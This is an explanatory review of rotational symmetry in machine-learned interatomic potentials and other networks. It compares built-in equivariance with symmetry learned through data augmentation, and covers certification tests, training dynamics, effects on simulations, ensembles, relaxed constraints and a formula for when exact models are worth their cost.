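Interatomic potentials are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers usually test them against quantum calculations, which take a lot of computing time. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) instead tests 64 pretrained potentials for properties that any correct potential must have, such as rotational symmetry. This requires no reference calculations, and the same tests apply to models trained on different materials.

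Each of their fourteen tests measures a deviation d from the exact value and converts it into a score:

S = exp(−d/λ).

The scale λ sets how strict the test is. The score is 1 for no deviation and 0.37 when d equals λ. For rotation, they turn a cluster of 13 atoms about its centre in eight random ways and average the changes in energy and in the forces, after turning the forces back. The score is

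S = exp(−(energy change / 1 meV + force change / 1 meV per Å)),

where 1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. They repeat the test for ten chemical elements and average the scores.

| Potential | Rotational symmetry | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, all versions | Built in | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | Built in | 0.997 |
| SevenNet-0 | Built in | 0.995 |
| Orb-v2 and Orb-v3, all versions | Learned | 0.000 |
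| PET-OAM-XL and PET-MAD-S | Learned | 0.000 |
| AllScAIP, both versions | Learned | 0.000 |

Other models fell in between. Three versions of UMA scored from 0.65 to 0.91. Two versions of EquiformerV2 scored only 0.02 and 0.05, although its developers call it an equivariant transformer, so a model's description can't replace measuring it.

A potential that scores 0.000 can still be useful. An average below 0.0005 over ten elements means that each element scored below 0.005, so its energy and force changes added up to more than 5.3 on the meV scale. A force change of 8 meV per Å is enough to give a score of 0.0003, whereas potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned on one material had ordinary force errors of 55 to 151 meV per Å. Changes of 8 meV and 800 meV both round to a score of zero, so a user needs the deviations themselves to judge the effect on a simulation.

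Rounding affects the comparison too. Only 14 of the 64 potentials, all from the MACE and DPA families, could run in FP64. The rest ran in FP32, so Hänseroth and Dreßler treat those models' scores on the most sensitive tests as lower bounds.

The rotation test was checked on a simple formula for the energy between atoms, deliberately broken by adding a term that depends on each atom's position along a fixed axis. The cluster's total energy did not change under rotation, but the forces changed by 210 meV per Å and the score fell to zero. Four atoms at the ends of a cross, each one unit from the centre, show how the total energy can stay the same. The sum of their squared horizontal positions is 2cos²θ + 2sin²θ = 2 at every angle, although each atom's position changes. An audit should therefore check every output and include inputs without such symmetry.

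Passing the rotation test does not cover reflections. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation but 0.035 on a test of how it handles mirror images.

A model can also keep its symmetry and fail for other reasons. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a MACE model in three ways on a narrow dataset. The version with the lowest force error on held-out data still passed the rotation test at machine precision but failed several other tests. Its simulation of a related sulphur crystal, which should have stayed at 300 kelvin, reached nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and broke down at step 140. The original model and the other two versions completed all 10,000 steps.

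## Choosing between built-in and learned symmetry

Engineers who know a task's symmetry can train an unconstrained model with data augmentation instead of building the symmetry in. If the remaining error matters, they can average the model's predictions over several orientations. Some of the best current models of molecules and materials work this way, even though the underlying physics has exact rotational symmetry.

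### Why some models drop exact rotation symmetry

Layers equivariant to 3D rotation need specialized operations, which current hardware handles less efficiently than plain matrix products. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* cites reports that such networks run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because programmers have spent less time optimizing their code. They can also be harder to train, since several studies found that relaxing exact equivariance improved learning. An unconstrained model avoids these problems but has some extra error because it learns the symmetry imperfectly. For a fixed amount of computing time, the better choice depends on whether this error is a bigger disadvantage than the equivariant model's lower speed and harder training.

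AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, is the best-known example of relying on learned rather than built-in symmetry. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* that it relaxed the strict equivariance of earlier versions. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) write in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* that its developers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture and used data augmentation instead.

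Models without built-in rotational symmetry have also become competitive as interatomic potentials. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) scaled one such model, PET, to 730 million parameters and trained it on three large materials databases. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, PET had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for the best of four leading rivals. It had the lowest error on a measure of crystal vibrations, 0.119 compared with 0.125 for NequIP, which has the symmetry built in. PET's scores come from averaging its predictions over a grid of rotations, although the averaging made a significant difference only to the relaxed structures.

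On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than the strongest competing model, eSEN, on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET trained for three times as many epochs (passes through the data) because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. But each epoch took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models needed about the same amount in total.

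### How quickly networks learn rotation

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* tracked three unconstrained models through training, measuring the share of their squared loss on held-out data that came from equivariance error.

| Model and task | Parameters | Training examples | Share after 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, forces on atoms | 1 to 6 million | 500 to 950,000 | About 0.1% | 0.006% at the end |
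| Proteína, generating protein backbones | 60 and 400 million | About 200 to 225,000 | Below 1% | Up to 6% after a million steps |
| VoxMol, removing noise from molecular densities | 7 to 111 million | 11,000 to 1.1 million | About 2% | 5 to 10% after 50,000 steps |

The share of the loss due to equivariance error fell early in training, in about the same number of steps at every model and dataset size. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the loss. The part due to equivariance error was 10 to 1,000 times better conditioned than the rest, meaning its steepest and flattest directions differed less, so gradient descent reduced it faster. The share often rose again later because the main prediction error kept falling while the equivariance error levelled off.

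These percentages understate how inconsistent predictions are between orientations, because they are shares of squared error. If equivariance error makes up 2% of the squared loss, predictions typically vary between orientations by about 14% of the total error. EScAIP is also an especially easy case, because its internal features are exactly rotation-invariant and only its last layer can break the symmetry. When it was trained on 5,000 molecules or fewer, its equivariance error fell early in training and then kept growing.

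Domina and colleagues measured the variation in a PET model trained on a wide range of materials and molecules. In the median case, it was 10% of the model's error for energies and, when the network predicted forces and stresses directly, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. Better symmetry alone would therefore have improved this model's accuracy only slightly.

Some symmetries are much harder to learn than others. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a model would need, assuming that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström:

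| Symmetry | Estimated copies per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Translation within a periodic cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Permutation of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

The rotation estimate counts the possible positions of a single atom 4 ångströms from the centre. It leaves out rotations about the line from the centre to that atom, and including them would raise the number to about 5 million. In practice, networks need far fewer copies. When EScAIP was trained on 500 molecules, one per step, its equivariance error reached its early low in the fourth epoch, after about 2,000 training examples. The ranking still matches engineering practice, since nearly all current potentials enforce permutation and translation symmetry, while several leave rotation to be learned.

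### Broken symmetry in simulations

A small equivariance error can still matter if a simulation depends on the symmetry. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested this with a PET model trained on 1,593 snapshots of bulk water, each given a new random orientation in every epoch. They ran simulations with the raw model and with its predictions averaged over 36 orientations.

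In liquid water, the raw model had almost no preferred direction. The molecules' arrangement and the speed at which they moved and turned were the same with and without averaging, within statistical error. In ice, averaging changed the forces by less than 1 meV per ångström, about a thousandth of their size.

The broken symmetry became visible in simulations of a single molecule in a vacuum, which was very different from the training data. The model predicted a small torque on the molecule although nothing else was present, so its angular momentum slowly changed direction instead of staying constant. At room temperature, the molecule was slightly more likely to be in some orientations than others, with energy differences of a fraction of the thermal energy. Averaging the predictions over 36 orientations greatly reduced the torque and made this bias too small to detect.

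Some remedies take less computation than averaging at every step. Langer and colleagues computed the averaged forces only once every ten steps. Another option is to rotate the atoms randomly before each prediction, so that errors tied to a particular direction cancel over time. This adds a little noise to the forces, which an ordinary simulated thermostat can absorb. The researchers also caution that testing cannot rule out rare inputs for which a model with broken symmetry gives grossly unphysical results.

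Crystals are more sensitive because their classification depends on exact symmetry. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystals and checked whether each kept its original symmetry. 70% did at the usual tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88% did at 0.1 ångström. A tiny distortion can therefore change which calculations are run next when software selects them by crystal symmetry.

Losing the symmetry is not always a disadvantage. Titanium atoms can form a body-centred cubic crystal, which is unstable at low temperature. The forces on the atoms are zero by symmetry, so an exactly equivariant model leaves them where they are. PET's small errors pushed the crystal into a stable arrangement. Someone studying the cubic form would need to prevent this, for instance by removing the part of each force that the crystal's symmetry forbids.

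### When an unconstrained network misses the target

Augmentation can teach a network a symmetry only if the network can represent the quantity it must predict. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a finely varying part of the electron density around each atom, described by spherical harmonics of degree 8. After 2,000 epochs, the standard PET model had learned nothing and predicted values close to zero. Its equivariance error had fallen during training, but only because a prediction of zero is the same in every orientation.

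PET normally receives the distances and directions to neighbouring atoms, which contain only spherical harmonics of degrees 0 and 1. Replacing these inputs with harmonics up to degree 2 made no difference, but the model learned the target when they went up to degree 4 or 8. The rest of the network remained unconstrained, so a small amount of built-in geometry was enough.

PET had a milder problem with a target that changes sign under reflection. It made no progress for about 120 epochs, then improved quickly once its internal features also began to change sign under reflection. An engineer who stopped training before then would have concluded that PET couldn't learn the task.

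### The case for building symmetry in

Most evidence for learned symmetry comes from inputs similar to the training data. Moskalev and colleagues concluded in 2023 that learned invariance depends on the data and becomes unreliable when the input distribution shifts. The isolated water molecule is a mild example. An exactly invariant model stays invariant under such shifts.

Exact models can also be more accurate for the same amount of computation. Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one on a simulated physics task. Each network received the positions of 3 to 10 colliding objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. Both networks were equivariant to permutations, so the comparison isolated rotations, translations and reflections. The direction of gravity was an input that turned with the scene, so the task had all three of these symmetries.

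The experiments used from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training, with several model sizes at each level. The test loss of both networks fell as a power of the computation, and the equivariant network was better by a similar factor at every level. With a fixed amount of computation and less data, the equivariant network was also better than the standard network without augmentation. Augmentation closed that gap when the standard network could train for enough epochs.

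The comparison measures compute in theoretical operations. Two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Until its code improves, its advantage might therefore disappear when the models are compared by training time. The largest runs were also small, since one modern GPU can perform 10¹⁹ operations in less than a day. The result contradicts the idea that built-in symmetry helps only when data is scarce, but it may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

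### Augmentation and scale in Wang's experiments

Wang tested whether an unconstrained model could match an exactly equivariant one if it had rotated training data, more parameters or more examples. Training on copies rotated over the whole group cut its orbit error ratio from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions and from 951 to 1.46 in three. With enough data, its average error over all orientations fell below the exact model's, but its equivariance error levelled off at 5 to 8%, compared with about 10⁻⁷ for the exact model.

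The remaining inconsistency had a small effect on control. In a simulated 3D task, Wang found that the final orientation error in unfamiliar orientations was 1.40 times that in familiar ones for an unconstrained model, 1.07 times for the same model with augmentation and 1.00 times for the exact model. The 95% interval for the augmented model was 1.01 to 1.12, so its error is probably larger in unfamiliar orientations, but the difference may be very small.

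The results were much worse when the rotated copies covered only part of the group, and neither more data nor more parameters made up for the missing orientations. Wang increased the number of training scenes 16-fold and used networks with up to 313 times as many parameters as the exact model. The orbit error ratio rose from 30 to 49 in two dimensions and stayed between 41 and 106 in three. The rise was partly because extra data lowered the error faster on covered orientations than on uncovered ones.

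In another experiment, Wang trained the unconstrained model fully on increasing amounts of data from a narrow range of orientations. Its error over all orientations fell to 2.4 times the exact model's at about 2,000 examples, then rose to about 4 times by 8,192, as the model fitted the training orientations more closely.

Wang also tried to make an unconstrained model equivariant by changing how it makes predictions. Averaging over the 60 rotations of an icosahedron gave a ratio of 1.16 and an equivariance error of about 1%, but predictions took 85 times as long. Canonicalization by principal axes needed only one run per prediction and gave a ratio of 1.00 and an error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, except on inputs whose principal axes are nearly tied. For an engineer with a good unconstrained model and few symmetric inputs, canonicalization may be the most practical way to get the guarantee.

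Most of these laptop-scale experiments simulated dynamics that the exact model could represent well, which helped its accuracy but not its symmetry. The results therefore support the conclusion about missing orientations more strongly than any prediction about large models.

### Relaxed constraints

When a symmetry holds only approximately, an exact model cannot represent the part of the task that breaks it. Engineers can add an unconstrained part to the model and penalise its size:

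f(x) = f_exact(x) + f_free(x), with the penalty β × average of ‖f_free(x)‖² added to the loss.

A large penalty β makes the model almost exactly symmetric, while a small one lets the unconstrained part dominate. Wang tested this on dynamics with a preferred axis. When the symmetry was badly broken, the exactly symmetric model's error was 225 times that of the model with the smallest penalty in two dimensions and 431 times in three. But the smallest-penalty model's error was 34 to 71 times as large on unseen orientations as on seen ones, compared with 1 to 1.5 times for the exactly symmetric model.

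A relaxed model is no longer guaranteed to be exactly equivariant if any unconstrained part is active. Even when the simulated symmetry was perfect, the model with the smallest penalty had an equivariance error about 100,000 times the rounding error. Relaxed models therefore need the same testing as unconstrained ones.

Penalizing equivariance error can also improve an existing unconstrained model. Domina and colleagues refitted only the last layer of PET, with a loss that included this error. For most outputs the gain was modest, because augmentation had already removed most of the equivariance error. For stress, which the model had learned late in training, the equivariance error halved while the prediction error rose by less than 1%.

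### Why the average of many networks becomes equivariant

Augmentation does not guarantee symmetry in a single network, but it does in the average of infinitely many. Gerken and Kessel proved this in 2024 for infinitely wide networks and finite groups. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of ordinary width and to continuous groups such as rotations.

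Let f_A be a network with weights A. In a suitable architecture, transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights the opposite way and then transforming the output:

f_A(gx) = g f_B(x), where B = g⁻¹A.

For a convolutional network and quarter-turns, for instance, B contains the same filters turned backwards. Now average over many networks that start from different random weights. If A and g⁻¹A are always equally likely, averaging f_B gives the same result as averaging f_A, so

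average of f_A(gx) = g × average of f_A(x).

With ordinary random initialization, the weights A and g⁻¹A are equally likely. Training keeps them equally likely if the augmentation draws transformations uniformly from the whole group, because the loss is then the same for A and g⁻¹A, and transforming the weights transforms each training step in the same way. This doesn't depend on the training inputs, so the average network is equivariant even on data unlike anything in training.

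The researchers checked this with 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated handwritten digits. After ten epochs, the average network gave a rotated digit the same label as the upright one about 99% of the time. For greyscale photographs, the figure was about 96%, even though the labels were meaningless because the networks had been trained only on digits.

A second set of networks used lopsided filters. A quarter-turn changes these filters into shapes that the architecture does not allow, which violates the theorem's condition, and agreement on the photographs fell to about 89%.

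Training in practice departs from the theorem in several other ways:

- An ensemble usually has a handful of members, so their individual errors don't cancel completely.
- Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network all start from the same weights, which have no reason to be symmetric.
- Augmentation often covers only a limited range, such as 15 degrees either way.
- The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's separate rescaling of each weight is harmless if the group only rearranges weights, as quarter-turns of a filter do, but not for general rotations.

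Getting symmetry from an ensemble also takes a lot of computation. For quarter-turns, averaging one network over the four orientations gives exact symmetry in four runs instead of 1,000. The theorem is more useful to someone who already runs an ensemble for another reason, such as estimating uncertainty, because they get better symmetry with no extra computation.

### When the group is unknown

Engineers must know the group in advance to build exact layers. If they don't, a model may be able to learn it from examples. Dinh and Deny (2026) study learned latent operators, which act on a network's internal features in place of a known transformation of the input. If E(x) stands for the features of x and g is a transformation, the network learns a matrix T such that E(gx) is close to TE(x). If T represents a turn of 10 degrees, applying it nine times represents a quarter-turn, even if training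 contained only small turns. Each application adds some error, so the result is approximate.

Wang instead searches for transformations that commute with an existing model, then trains a new model with a penalty for failing to commute with them. In a simulated test, this removed 54% of the extra error at unseen orientations, the same share as when the penalty used the true group. A learned group can also guide the design of an exact model, once an engineer has confirmed that the task has that symmetry.

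### How many transformed inputs justify an exact model

When an exact model is less accurate on familiar inputs, the choice depends on how often transformed inputs occur, as it did for the ModelNet40 networks. Let e be the exact model's error, which is the same on original and transformed inputs. Let u be the other model's error on original inputs, t its error on transformed ones, and q the share of inputs in use that are transformed. The other model's average error is

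(1 − q)u + qt = u + q(t − u).

This is larger than e when

q > (e − u) / (t − u).

The threshold is the exact model's extra error on original inputs, divided by the other model's rise in error on transformed ones.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Edixhoven and colleagues, the exact network was 1.39 points less accurate on upright images than the approximately equivariant one. Over the three non-upright turns, the approximate network's average accuracy was (4 × 79.19 − 94.80)/3 = 73.99%, which is 20.81 points below its accuracy on upright images. The threshold is therefore 1.39/20.81, or about 6.7% of inputs. Using the four-turn average, which includes upright images, would give 8.9%.

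The same calculation gives a threshold of 12.6% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the exact network was slightly more accurate even on upright images, so it was the better choice at any share of rotated images. Small measurement errors can shift the threshold noticeably. If the difference on upright CIFAR-10 images were half a point larger or smaller, the threshold would move by 2.4 percentage points.

The comparison should use the best available alternative, often a network trained with augmentation. If augmentation makes t nearly equal to u, the threshold can be very high. If t is below e, as in Wang's runs with full augmentation and plenty of data, the exact model never has the lower average error. It can still be the better choice if a user needs the same answer in every orientation.

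The formula also treats all mistakes as equally costly. If a mistake on a transformed input costs w times as much as one on an original input, the exact model is better when

q/(1 − q) > (e − u) / (w(t − e)).

With w = 10, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 6.7% to 0.7%. An exactly invariant model can therefore be justified even for a rare orientation, if errors on it are serious.

### Other kinds of known structure

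The same reasoning applies to structure other than rotations and permutations. The objects in the collision task were rigid, so Brehmer and colleagues made both networks predict one translation and one rotation for each object instead of a new position for every corner. This improved accuracy substantially in preliminary tests. Rigidity was certain and easy to enforce, so there was no reason to make the networks learn it.

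Permutation symmetry is usually just as easy to build in, since a transformer that receives a set can leave out the position codes. Centring the input and averaging over mirror images are also easy to add.

Built-in energy conservation is harder to give up than built-in rotation symmetry. A potential conserves energy if it computes forces as the slope of a predicted energy. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times as fast, but the model then has to learn energy conservation. Bigi and colleagues found that direct-force models often did worse in simulations than energy-conserving ones with similar test errors. They recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training, or alongside energy-conserving forces in a simulation.

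If only part of a symmetry is certain, engineers can enforce that part and let the model learn the rest from data. For a robot, the enforced part might be rotation about the vertical axis. If the whole symmetry is only approximate, a relaxed constraint fits better, and engineers can choose the penalty β using held-out data that includes unfamiliar orientations.

Any structure a model has to learn needs testing, preferably on inputs where failures are easy to detect. For the water model, a single molecule in a vacuum was a better test than the liquid, because any torque on it had to be an error.
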